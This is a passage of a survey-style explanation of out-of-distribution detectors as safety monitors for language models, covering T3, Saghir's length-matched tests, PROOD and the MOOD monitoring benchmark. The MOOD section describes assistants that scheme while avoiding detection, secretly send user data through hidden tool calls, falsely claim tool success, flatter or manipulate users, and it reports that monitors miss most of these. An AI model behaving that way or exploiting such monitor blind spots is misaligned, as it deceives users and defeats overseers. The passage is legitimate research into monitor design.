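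Tuned models may also be more sensitive to wording than base models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that paraphrasing a question changed the chat version's answers more. A reference set with only one phrasing of each request may therefore poorly represent a tuned model's normal behaviour.

### Refusals

Developers train refusals to follow a pattern. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a classifier with a written rubric to sort responses into refusals in the desired style, refusals in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling ones), disallowed content and safe answers. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts. The sample refusals in the GPT-4 report begin with an apology or a description of the model's purpose, followed by a refusal in general terms and an invitation to ask another question.

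Refusals are uniform, so they should have low perplexity and features that lie close together. If the reference set includes refusals, new ones will look strongly in-distribution, even when they are needless. If the set contains only helpful answers, as a curated corpus might, refusals will look out-of-distribution even though they are the safest responses to harmful requests.

Labelling responses by their prompts can badly distort an experiment. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and complies with five. A detector that flags every refusal and nothing else appears to catch 95% of the harmful cases, but it misses all five unsafe responses. Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling each response according to its own content.

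### Does fine-tuning help feature detectors?

Researchers had usually fine-tuned a language model on the ID data before measuring distances, assuming this would adapt the features to the task. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning was necessary, using RoBERTa, an early language model similar to BERT. The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance, with features from the pretrained model and from the same model after ordinary training to classify the ID data.

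| ID data | OOD data | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Long film reviews | Short film-review excerpts | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories, same collection | 0.550 | 0.877 |

The pretrained features detected OOD text almost perfectly when it came from a different domain than the in-distribution data, but they were almost useless when it came from the same domain. On the newsgroup test, the pretrained model's miss rate was 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best fine-tuned model.

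Plots of the features suggest why. The pretrained model put each domain in its own cluster, so texts from other domains were easy to detect. Fine-tuning split the ID domain into one cluster per class, and texts from other domains often fell between these clusters. When the familiar and unfamiliar categories came from the same news collection, they overlapped in the pretrained features, and fine-tuning separated them. The Mahalanobis distance exaggerates the pretrained model's weakness on this test, though. With nearest neighbours, the pretrained model's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.925 after fine-tuning.

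Longer training can also weaken detection. With a version of fine-tuning that first continues pretraining on the ID data, AUROC on the newsgroup test fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping training early when a developer needs both accurate classification and good detection.

Studies that found fine-tuning helpful mostly tested shifts within a domain. In Ren and colleagues' test with BERT, both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution examples were requests to a task assistant. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result on CLINC150, a collection of such requests in 150 categories. A Mahalanobis detector that used the category labels reached 0.982, while their method, which needs no labels, reached at most 0.917. The findings conflict much less when we separate changes of domain from changes of content.

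Unsafe output from an assistant usually differs from safe output in content, as with the bank notice that asks for a password, so the test on news categories is the more relevant comparison. Instruction tuning may not help in the same way, because the gain in that test came from labels that divided the domain by subject. Instruction tuning has no such labels, and a model can learn to write good letters without separating honest ones from dishonest ones in its features.

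### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang and colleagues use the base model as well as the fine-tuned one. Their score is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give a text,

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

and a high value is taken as a sign of OOD text. Taking logs turns it into a sum over tokens,

log S(x) = Σ_t [log p_base(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_tuned(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})]

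which is the tuned model's total surprise minus the base model's. A rare surname surprises both models by about the same amount, so it largely cancels out. What remains is the effect of fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on legal documents. A long contract has a total surprise of 900 under the base model and 800 under the tuned one, while a short film review has 60 and 65. The contract looks far less familiar than the review if we use only the tuned model's surprise. Subtracting the base model's surprise gives a log ratio of −100 for the contract and 5 for the review, which correctly ranks the contract as more familiar.

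Optimal detection also requires the text's probability under the OOD distribution, which is unknown. Zhang and colleagues substitute the base model's probability, assuming that the base model covers human language in general. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD text is a uniformly random string of characters, which poorly describes what people write.

The next table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned only on the ID data. For the spam tests, this means ordinary messages.

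| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review excerpts | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | Other types of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in CLINC150 | Requests outside its categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
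| Emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The first row mostly reflects the greater length of the newsgroup posts, as in the earlier test with long and short film reviews. The gains on short requests are better evidence for the ratio.

Spam is the closest of these tests to unsafe text, and the results are mixed. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the ratio did worse on text messages. The base model also gives misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels the signal that would identify the spam. The same could happen with harmful text in a cipher. When they replaced the base model with one fine-tuned on spam, AUROC rose to between 0.998 and 1.000 on all three collections, but this requires labelled examples of what the detector should catch.

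The ratio is less reliable on text that the tuned model generates. Zhang and colleagues asked specialised models questions from outside their fields, let them answer and computed the ratio in several ways. With a maths model and general reading-comprehension questions, scoring the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.21, and scoring the answer given the question gave 0.74. With a legal model and questions about everyday physical tasks, scoring the answer alone gave 0.99, but scoring the answer given the question gave 0.0045, which means the ratio almost always ranked out-of-field text as more in-distribution than in-field text.

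A property of the ratio may explain this. If the answer y is sampled from the tuned model, the average of log S given the question equals

−KL(p_tuned ‖ p_base)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Generated answers therefore score below zero on average, on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. They score lowest wherever fine-tuning changed the model most, and that may be on the unfamiliar questions.

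For an assistant, the comparison would be between the chat model and its base. There is a good argument for trying it. Training from human feedback usually penalises moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, log(p_start/p_tuned) equals −r/β plus a constant for each prompt, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, so among responses to the same prompt, a higher ratio means a lower reward. If the reward model penalises harm, the ratio should detect harmful responses, although it would be measuring low reward rather than unfamiliarity.

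Real models may be far from that ideal. In the earlier fraudulent letter of 200 tokens, the tuned model gives the first token a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.8. Suppose the base model gives the first token 0.3 and each of the others 0.6. The first token then adds 2.7 to the log ratio and the other 199 subtract 57.2, for a total of −54.5. A harmless toast of the same length, with each token given 0.3 by the base model and 0.4 by the tuned one, scores −57.5. The letter scores only 3 higher, and ordinary differences in length and style could easily outweigh that. For example, a toast 11 tokens shorter with the same probabilities per token would score about the same as the letter.

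## Experiments on whether unsafe text scores as unfamiliar

The reference set determines what "unfamiliar" means. The fourth premise of the argument for transfer is that unsafe text is unfamiliar in that sense, and more so than safe text. Only experiments can show whether this is true. Two papers from 2026 tested it on Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments, and got opposite results. One detector separated toxic comments from safe text with an AUROC of 0.968. The other had an AUROC of 0.467, so it had a slight tendency to rate toxic comments as more familiar than harmless ones. The studies used different detectors and different safe text, and the difference in safe text probably matters more.

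### Safe use as a typical set

*Trust The Typical* makes the strongest case that OOD detection can catch harm. It argues that even varied legitimate requests occupy a fairly small region of feature space, called the typical set. Adversarial prompts, it argues, must fall outside this region because they exploit a model by deviating from natural language. If this is right, a developer would need to describe only safe use, without listing every possible harm.

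The term "typical" comes from information theory, where it describes the region that contains most examples, which can be far from the average. If 1,024 independent features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared distance from the mean is 1,024, so most examples lie in a thin shell about 32 away from it. Hardly any lie near the centre, although the density is highest there. The paper finds such a shell in the features of 10,000 texts from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. This doesn't show that harmful text lies outside the shell. A jailbreak padded with junk characters probably does, but insults and fraudulent letters may not, because people write them in natural language.

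The paper's detector, T3, runs each text through three encoders, which are small models that turn a text into a single list of numbers. In each encoder's feature space, it draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around the new text, large enough to reach the k-th nearest of the other texts under test. It then computes four measures:

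- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there is only one feature, k is 1, and the reference texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

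| New text | Nearest other text under test | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

With three encoders, each text gets twelve numbers. T3 fits a density model to the numbers from safe texts only, and gives a new text a high score if its numbers are improbable under that model. The paper tests two density models, a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training examples.

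In the last two rows of the example, the text at 8 is equally far from the reference set, but its recall and coverage change with the other texts under test. Without recall and coverage, T3 was much less accurate. On four test sets, it had error rates of 21% to 35% at the paper's standard threshold when it used only precision and density, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% when it used all four measures. Normal recall also depends on batch size. For safe text, it averages k divided by the number of texts under test, so with k = 5 it is 0.5% in a batch of 1,000 and about 16% in a batch of 32. A single attack among thousands of ordinary requests may therefore score differently from the same attack in a batch full of similar ones. An operator would need to test T3 with a realistic batch size and share of harmful text.

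### How T3 performed

In the main tests, T3 scored prompts and social media posts, not model output. The reference set contained about 40,000 prompts from instruction datasets. The table gives AUROCs for both versions of T3, nine OOD detectors the team adapted from image classification, and the guard model DuoGuard. OffensEval contains offensive posts, and the last four rows cover sets of harmful requests.

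| Harmful text | T3, mixture | T3, SVM | Nine adapted detectors | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 0.34 to 0.74 | 0.879 |
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.28 to 0.75 | 0.827 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.27 to 0.59 | 0.824 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.682 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.22 to 0.72 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.16 to 0.80 | 0.842 |

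T3 did very well on toxic posts. On Civil Comments, only Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored higher, and only slightly, at 0.971. T3 was clearly worse than DuoGuard on BeaverTails and XSTest, and on XSTest even fDBD, one of the adapted detectors, beat both versions of T3. BeaverTails and XSTest consist largely of plainly worded questions, which resemble instruction data more than insults on a news site do.

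The nine adapted detectors performed badly, but the way some were adapted gave them little chance of working. Several need a classifier's logits, so the team trained a small classifier to distinguish the safe texts from synthetic background text and used its logits. That task doesn't teach the classifier to tell one kind of safe request from another. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, the team fitted the class Gaussian to a random subset of the safe data and the background Gaussian to all of it. Both Gaussians therefore estimate the same distribution, so the score is mostly noise.

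Detectors that need no such workaround provide better evidence. On Civil Comments, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.57, the Mahalanobis distance 0.62 and nearest neighbours 0.80. On BeaverTails, the standard feature-density detectors scored below chance, with 0.25 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.22 for nearest neighbours, so both usually rated harmful requests as more familiar than held-out safe ones.

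T3's own results also depend on the encoders. With larger encoders, the SVM version's AUROC on Civil Comments fell to 0.88 at 4 billion parameters and 0.92 at 8 billion. T3 still beat the adapted detectors, but a developer can't assume that a larger encoder makes a better detector.

*Trust The Typical* also claims up to 40 times fewer false positives than guard models, but its reported error rates are probably miss rates on harmful prompts. The paper calls its error rate FPR@95, which would make it a share of the safe prompts. However, one test used 46 attack prompts and 250 held-out safe ones, and the reported rate of 4.35% is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. Another used 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and its rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600 but not a whole number out of 1,500. The rate for the paper's method, T3, was 17% on Civil Comments, and on BeaverTails it was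 78% or 88%, depending on the version.

The comparison also puts guard models that output only "safe" or "unsafe" at a disadvantage. The team gave each answer a fixed score, which leaves very few thresholds to choose from. A guard that labels 80% of harmful texts unsafe can reach 95% recall only if every text is flagged, so its error rate is 100% even if it rarely labels safe text unsafe. When the team used one such guard's probabilities instead, its error rate on Civil Comments dropped from 100% to 82%.

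### Differences in source and style

A toxic comment on a news site differs from an instruction prompt in many ways besides toxicity. It reacts to an article, it may address another commenter, and it doesn't ask an assistant to do anything. A detector that relied only on these differences would separate toxic comments from instruction prompts almost perfectly, but it would flag harmless comments as often as toxic ones. Bai and colleagues' measure of distance from helpful conversations had a similar weakness.

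The best evidence against this explanation comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark with both toxic prompts and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The team fitted T3 to 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 toxic ones. The SVM version had an AUROC of 0.934. Both groups came from the same benchmark, so a difference between collections can't explain this score, although the groups may still differ in phrasing. The result suggests that a reference set should include safe requests close to the boundary with unsafe ones.

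The paper also tests HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 detected the rewritten requests with an AUROC of 0.98, which the paper presents as evidence that T3 can catch attacks that resemble safe text. But HILL produced all 46 attack prompts and the safe prompts came from a different dataset, so T3 may have detected HILL's rewriting style.

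The most relevant test for a monitor used model responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which pairs a response people preferred with one they rejected for the same prompt. With preferred responses as the safe reference, T3 and every other method tested had an AUROC of about 0.5. The paper attributes this to the reference data, since many preferred responses contain profanity, and concludes that T3 works when the safe set is well curated. That explanation is reasonable, and a rejected response isn't necessarily unsafe. But a monitor has to compare responses that share a source and often a subject, and this was the only test of that kind. The paper's appendix also lists hh-rlhf as one of four sources of safe text in the main tests, while the main text names only the other three and says they contain nothing harmful.

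### Multilingual tests and streaming speed

T3's AUROC on a multilingual set of toxic prompts varied little by language, from 0.977 in Russian to 0.982 in Portuguese. *Trust The Typical* takes this as a sign that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in all languages. It describes the detector as trained only on English. The safe set consisted of 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, and the paper reports no separate set for each language. OpenAssistant's full collection is multilingual, and the paper doesn't describe filtering it for English, so some of the safe prompts may have been in other languages.

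If the harmless examples were in English, T3 was comparing them with toxic Japanese, and a simple language detector would have done well. The difference in language can't fully explain the result, because T3 also reached 0.980 on toxic prompts in English. But the test doesn't measure how often T3 flags harmless requests in Japanese, which is what a Japanese user would most want to know.

T3 can also run while a model is writing. The team added it to vLLM, a widely used system for running language models, and had it check the text every 20 tokens. This increased generation time by 1.5% for 500 prompts (from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds) and by 6% for 5,000 prompts. The slowdown was small because T3 worked in batches and ran when the graphics processor would otherwise have been idle. The team generated the text with a small model of 125 million parameters because faster generation leaves the detector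 less time for each check. The test measured only speed, not whether T3 caught harmful output.

### Toxic and harmless text from the same source

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, removed the difference in source by taking safe and unsafe text from the same dataset. The study scored only inputs, not generated responses, and used language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Most results come from Qwen3 0.6B.

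The main detector summarises each text with nine numbers. These include measures of how much the direction of the features changes from one layer to the next and how the variation between tokens grows or shrinks through the network. The detector then computes the text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 normal examples, and a larger distance counts as more unfamiliar.

A detector can score well just by responding to text length. In the spam data, spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as normal ones, and in the jailbreak data, jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as benign prompts. To control for this, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by length, drew equal numbers of normal and abnormal texts from each bin, and computed AUROC on that sample. The table shows the effect on four detectors. The first three adapt published methods. Input-D²H measures how spread out the token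 features are and how far they drift between layers, CED compares distances to several groups of reference texts, and Input-TV measures how much the distance from normal text changes between layers.

| Detector | Jailbreak, all | Jailbreak, matched | Spam, all | Spam, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Input-TV | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |
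| Nine-feature distance | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Matching the two groups by length reduced Input-D²H, the best spam detector on the unmatched data, to close to chance. The difference in length had also hidden a spam signal in Input-TV, which looked useless before matching. Matching kept only 30% of the spam data, so the matched figures apply to lengths that both groups share. An operator whose spam is longer could use length as a signal, but a spammer can easily write shorter messages.

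The nine-feature distance still detected toxic text poorly after length matching. The next table compares it with a linear classifier that used the same nine features but learned from labelled examples. All figures are AUROCs on length-matched test data.

| Data | Unfamiliar class | Labelled classifier | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSpeech (tweets) | Hateful | 0.644 | 0.444 |
| ToxicChat (chatbot conversations) | Toxic | 0.656 | 0.457 |
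| Civil Comments | Toxic | 0.555 | 0.467 |
| TweetEval | Ironic | 0.614 | 0.435 |

The classifier was weak, but it ranked hateful tweets in the right direction, so the features contained some information about hate. The distance used the same information but ranked the tweets backwards. The irony result suggests that this reversal is not limited to toxicity. On ToxicChat, the held-out sample was too small to confirm the reversal (95% interval 0.374 to 0.540).

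The Civil Comments test is the most careful of these. It counted comments with a toxicity rating of at most 0.10 as normal and those rated at least 0.80 as toxic. A first round gave an AUROC of 0.478, with an interval that included 0.5. Saghir then fixed the features, the direction of the score and the sample sizes before extracting features from the official test set, where the interval was 0.448 to 0.487, entirely below 0.5. The reversal is therefore probably real but small. Without length matching, the AUROC was 0.496.

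### How a more distant group can get lower scores

It seems odd that a group can be different from the reference set and yet get lower distance scores. The explanation is that a detector scores individual texts, and their distances depend on how spread out the group is as well as on where its centre lies. With a single feature, a group's mean squared distance from the reference mean is

(group mean − reference mean)² + group variance

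Suppose a reference group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and a second group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared distance from the reference mean is 0² + 2² = 4 for the reference group and 1² + 1² = 2 for the second group. The second group's members are therefore closer to the reference mean on average, even though the group is centred elsewhere. If both groups follow a normal distribution, using distance from the reference mean to detect the second group gives an AUROC of about 0.41.

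The same identity holds for the Mahalanobis distance with many features. If group G has mean ν and covariance C, and the reference set has mean μ and inverse covariance P, then the mean squared distance is

(ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC)

where the first term measures how far away the centre is and the second, the trace of PC, measures the spread. On the held-out HateSpeech data, the centre term was 0.38 higher for hateful tweets than for normal ones, but the spread term was 2.08 lower. On Civil Comments, the differences were +0.18 and −0.53.

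One plausible reason is that normal text covers many subjects and moods, while hateful text mostly repeats a few. Saghir doesn't identify the cause, and how the datasets were collected may also contribute. Whatever the reason, a varied reference set makes this problem more likely, and a general assistant needs a very varied one.

To test whether spread affects the ranking, Saghir moved the features of the abnormal texts toward or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the normal texts. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat. On spam, where the abnormal texts had been more spread out than the normal ones, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. On Civil Comments, it rose only to 0.488, because equal spread corrects the average distance but not necessarily the order of individual texts. This adjustment can't be used to fix a detector in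 practice, because it requires knowing which texts are abnormal.

A more practical idea, and one closer to the notion of a typical set, is to flag unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones. Saghir tried this by estimating how common each distance is among normal texts. On Civil Comments, AUROC rose from 0.468 to 0.502, so the scores were no longer reversed but were about as accurate as guessing. AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam and from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreaks. The idea therefore doesn't always help, but this experiment tested typicality for a single number, so it is weak evidence about T3, which uses twelve.

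### Where no reversal occurred

Unsafe text sometimes scores as unfamiliar. On held-out data, the nine-feature distance had an AUROC of 0.742 on spam and 0.657 on jailbreaks, although the jailbreak sample was too small to rule out chance. The jailbreaks and benign prompts also came from different collections, so the jailbreak result may reflect differences between the collections rather than between unsafe and benign text.

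Saghir also examined ten earlier evaluations. The detector was clearly better than chance on five: JailbreakBench (AUROC 0.623), prompt injections (0.711), and three sets in which the unfamiliar texts differed in meaning, such as news on another subject. The other five were inconclusive, including two sets of offensive or toxic text (0.477 and 0.460). The detector was not clearly worse than chance on any of the ten. Attacks with an unusual form therefore seem easier to detect than ordinary text with toxic content.

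Changing the detector changes which data the problem occurs on. The next table gives AUROCs for four scores on the same length-matched development texts, with each score's direction fixed in advance. The nearest-neighbours score uses the average of the final layer's features.

| Data | Energy | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Nine-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
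| HateSpeech | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Spam | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

No score ranked text in the right direction on all four held-out tests. Nearest neighbours was excellent on spam but badly reversed on ToxicChat, while energy and perplexity showed the opposite pattern. A developer who chose a detector by testing it on one kind of harm could therefore deploy one that is worse than guessing on another. Using labelled examples to choose the direction for each kind of harm helps only modestly. For the nine-feature distance, it raised the average AUROC over the four tests from 0.575 to 0.625.

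### Comparing the two Civil Comments results

The two results on Civil Comments are compatible because they come from different comparisons. T3 separates toxic news comments from instruction prompts with an AUROC of 0.968, but its safe examples included no harmless comments, so it wasn't tested on separating toxic comments from harmless ones. Saghir's test did compare toxic comments with harmless ones of similar length, and its AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than chance. That test used one distance based on nine features of a small model. It doesn't show that T3 would also fail, since T3 uses different features and compares each text with its neighbours instead of a single centre.

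A detector that responds only to whether a text is a news comment would have an AUROC of 1 for separating toxic comments from instruction prompts and 0.5 for separating toxic comments from harmless ones. T3's AUROC of 0.968 could reflect this kind of detection, sensitivity to toxicity, or a mixture. Running T3 on harmless comments would show which. If it flagged them about as often as toxic ones, its high AUROC would come from the source of the texts rather than their toxicity.

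Saghir's comparison is closer to the real conditions of monitoring model output, because an assistant's safe and unsafe responses come from the same model and are often in the same style. T3's test is closer to the conditions of a service with a narrow purpose, which can treat almost any news comment as off-topic.

### Training on synthetic outliers

A developer can also train a detector on artificial examples of unfamiliar text. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used Llama 3 70B to write such examples, then trained Llama 2 13B to sort text into three classes: acceptable, harmful and OOD. They tested it on Civil Comments and on prompts paired with model responses from BeaverTails, so this study did score model output.

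In these experiments, however, toxic and harmless comments both counted as in-distribution, because the classifier was trained to tell them apart. The OOD texts were kinds it had not been trained to judge, such as maths problems or other types of harm. The table gives AUROCs for MSP and the energy score on an ordinary two-class classifier, for the three-class model with synthetic outliers, and for the same three-class design trained on real OOD examples. The BeaverTails reference data contained safe responses and only one category of harm, non-violent unethical behaviour.

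| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Energy | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

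The last two rows are the most useful for safety because they test a classifier trained on one kind of harm on generations containing another. MSP and energy detected the new harms poorly. Synthetic outliers helped, but the miss rate was still 56% for sexual content, drugs and weapons and 66% for discrimination and hate speech. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* studies the problem of new harms in whole monitoring pipelines.

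To use the synthetic method, a developer also needs some idea of what unfamiliar text the detector will meet. Abbas and colleagues say the method removes the need for external OOD data, but their prompt for maths problems asks for word problems with worked solutions in the same answer format as the test set. Writing such a prompt requires knowing a good deal about the unfamiliar text. The detector can generalise somewhat, since a model trained on synthetic toxic statements and maths problems missed none of a set of Python exercises absent from its training data.

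The three-class model failed to recognise 145 ToxiGen statements as OOD, but it still classified 111 of them correctly as acceptable or harmful.

### Scoring the prompt and response together

A prompt may be ambiguous until we see the response. For example, a question about how to kill a child may concern a child process in an operating system. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore scores the prompt and response together.

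PROOD starts from a label such as "harmful or illegal". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, and answers each one. The detector turns each prompt and each response into a list of numbers and joins the two lists. It then fits one Gaussian to the pairs that fit the label and another to the rest. A new pair's score is the log of the ratio between its likelihoods under the two Gaussians. To keep the covariance manageable, Tint assumes that each number in the prompt's list correlates only with the number in the same position in the response's list.

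Tint calls its method OOD detection, but the method models harm as well as safety. The examples are synthetic, so they don't have to be collected, but a small guard model trained on the same pairs would use the same information. The results are therefore weak evidence that unsafe text is unfamiliar.

PROOD still performed well. On AdvBench, its AUROC was 0.979, although the safe prompts came from a different collection, SelfInstruct. On OR-Bench, where safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, its average F1 score was 0.927, compared with 0.911 for GPT-4 used as a judge.

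The comparison with other detectors on AdvBench is less reliable. COOD, which scores only the prompt, has a reported AUROC of 0.821 and an FPR@95 of 7.8%. These figures can't both be right, because a detector that catches 95% of harmful prompts while flagging 7.8% of safe ones has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.88. The figures for a simpler distance method are inconsistent in the same way.

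Refusals may also explain part of PROOD's success. The labels describe the prompts, and Llama 3 probably refuses many of the harmful ones, so PROOD could do well just by flagging refusals. Tint suggests that responses help because attackers can disguise a prompt but not the model's answer, which is also consistent with PROOD flagging refusals.

PROOD can also work during generation. It recomputes the score after each token and stops as soon as the probability of harm rises above 0.99 or falls below 0.01. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it treats the text as in-distribution. Twenty tokens may be enough to recognise a refusal, but TrajGuard often needed more to detect a harmful response.

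## Out-of-distribution scores in runtime safety monitors

A runtime monitor can run an OOD detector alongside a guard model to catch harms missing from the guard's labelled examples. Dylan Feng, Pragya Srivastava and others tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark they called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). With OOD detectors added, their guard models caught more unsafe conversations, but every combination missed almost all of the insecure code and one kind of deception. The detector that helped most also flagged nearly every safe conversation in an unfamiliar language.

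### How MOOD works

Because few harms are new to commercial guard models, Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset and had a language model write responses with a specified level of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each response was, and they used the scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe. They tested the guards on seven failures they had kept out of the training data.

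| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims success with a software function that failed or doesn't exist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly calls a function, for example to send the user's data elsewhere | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 |
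| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 1,499 |

The jailbreak, tool and code sets have unfamiliar prompts. The other three sets have unfamiliar responses to prompts from the same source as the training data, so a detector can't succeed on them just by flagging prompts from a new source.

To check whether the failures were new to the guards, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the guards' training data for each one. It found a match in less than 3% of conversations for six of the failures and in 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most matches to the language model's errors, but the guards caught controlling behaviour more often than any other unseen failure, so it may not have been entirely new to them.

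Each guard was a pretrained language model with a classifier as its output layer. For the perplexity score, the team fine-tuned another model on safe conversations and averaged over every token, including the user's. For the Mahalanobis distance, they fitted one Gaussian to the guard's final-layer features at the last token of safe conversations. They then combined the scores as a weighted sum,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

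and chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kinds. This avoids tuning on the unseen failures, but it does require labelled unsafe examples.

In a weighted sum, a low guard score can offset a high detector score. Suppose the detector's weight λ is 0.03, the threshold is 3 and a conversation has a Mahalanobis distance of 90, which adds 2.7 to its score. If the guard's score is 1, the total is 3.7 and the monitor flags the conversation. If the guard's score is −4, which indicates high confidence that the conversation is safe, the total is −1.3 and the monitor does not flag it.

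The team set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. Each threshold therefore depends on only about 22 conversations.

### What the combinations caught

The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B. The first row covers unsafe conversations of the kind in the training data.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
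|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
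| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's headline averages include the familiar harms. Over the seven unseen failures alone, average recall was 31.3% for the guard, 36.3% with perplexity added, 38.1% with the Mahalanobis distance added and 39.2% with both. Together, the detectors added about eight percentage points on the failures they were meant to catch, and the monitor still missed three in five of those unsafe conversations.

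The monitor flags 1% of safe conversations, so flagging at random would catch about 1% of each type of failure. The results for insecure code and missing tools are close to that. With perplexity added, the monitor caught only 0.1% of the missing-tool conversations, so it flagged these lies less often than safe conversations.

Feng and colleagues found a likely reason by looking at perplexity token by token. Flattery raised it throughout a sycophantic response, but a false claim about a function call affected only a few tokens, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted the effect. Flaws in code seem hard to detect even with labels. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on a model's internal features scored a vulnerable function above its corrected version in 61% to 67% of pairs when tested on types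 of weakness it hadn't seen. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of the Mahalanobis distance's gain came from the guard's labelled training data. It raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% with last-token features from the guard, but only to 39.4% with the same kind of features from the original pretrained model. Training the guard to separate safe from unsafe conversations evidently produced features that also helped distinguish some new harms. This is a good reason to attach an OOD detector to a guard, but only weak evidence that a detector built without examples of harm would work.

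### Larger guards and more varied training data

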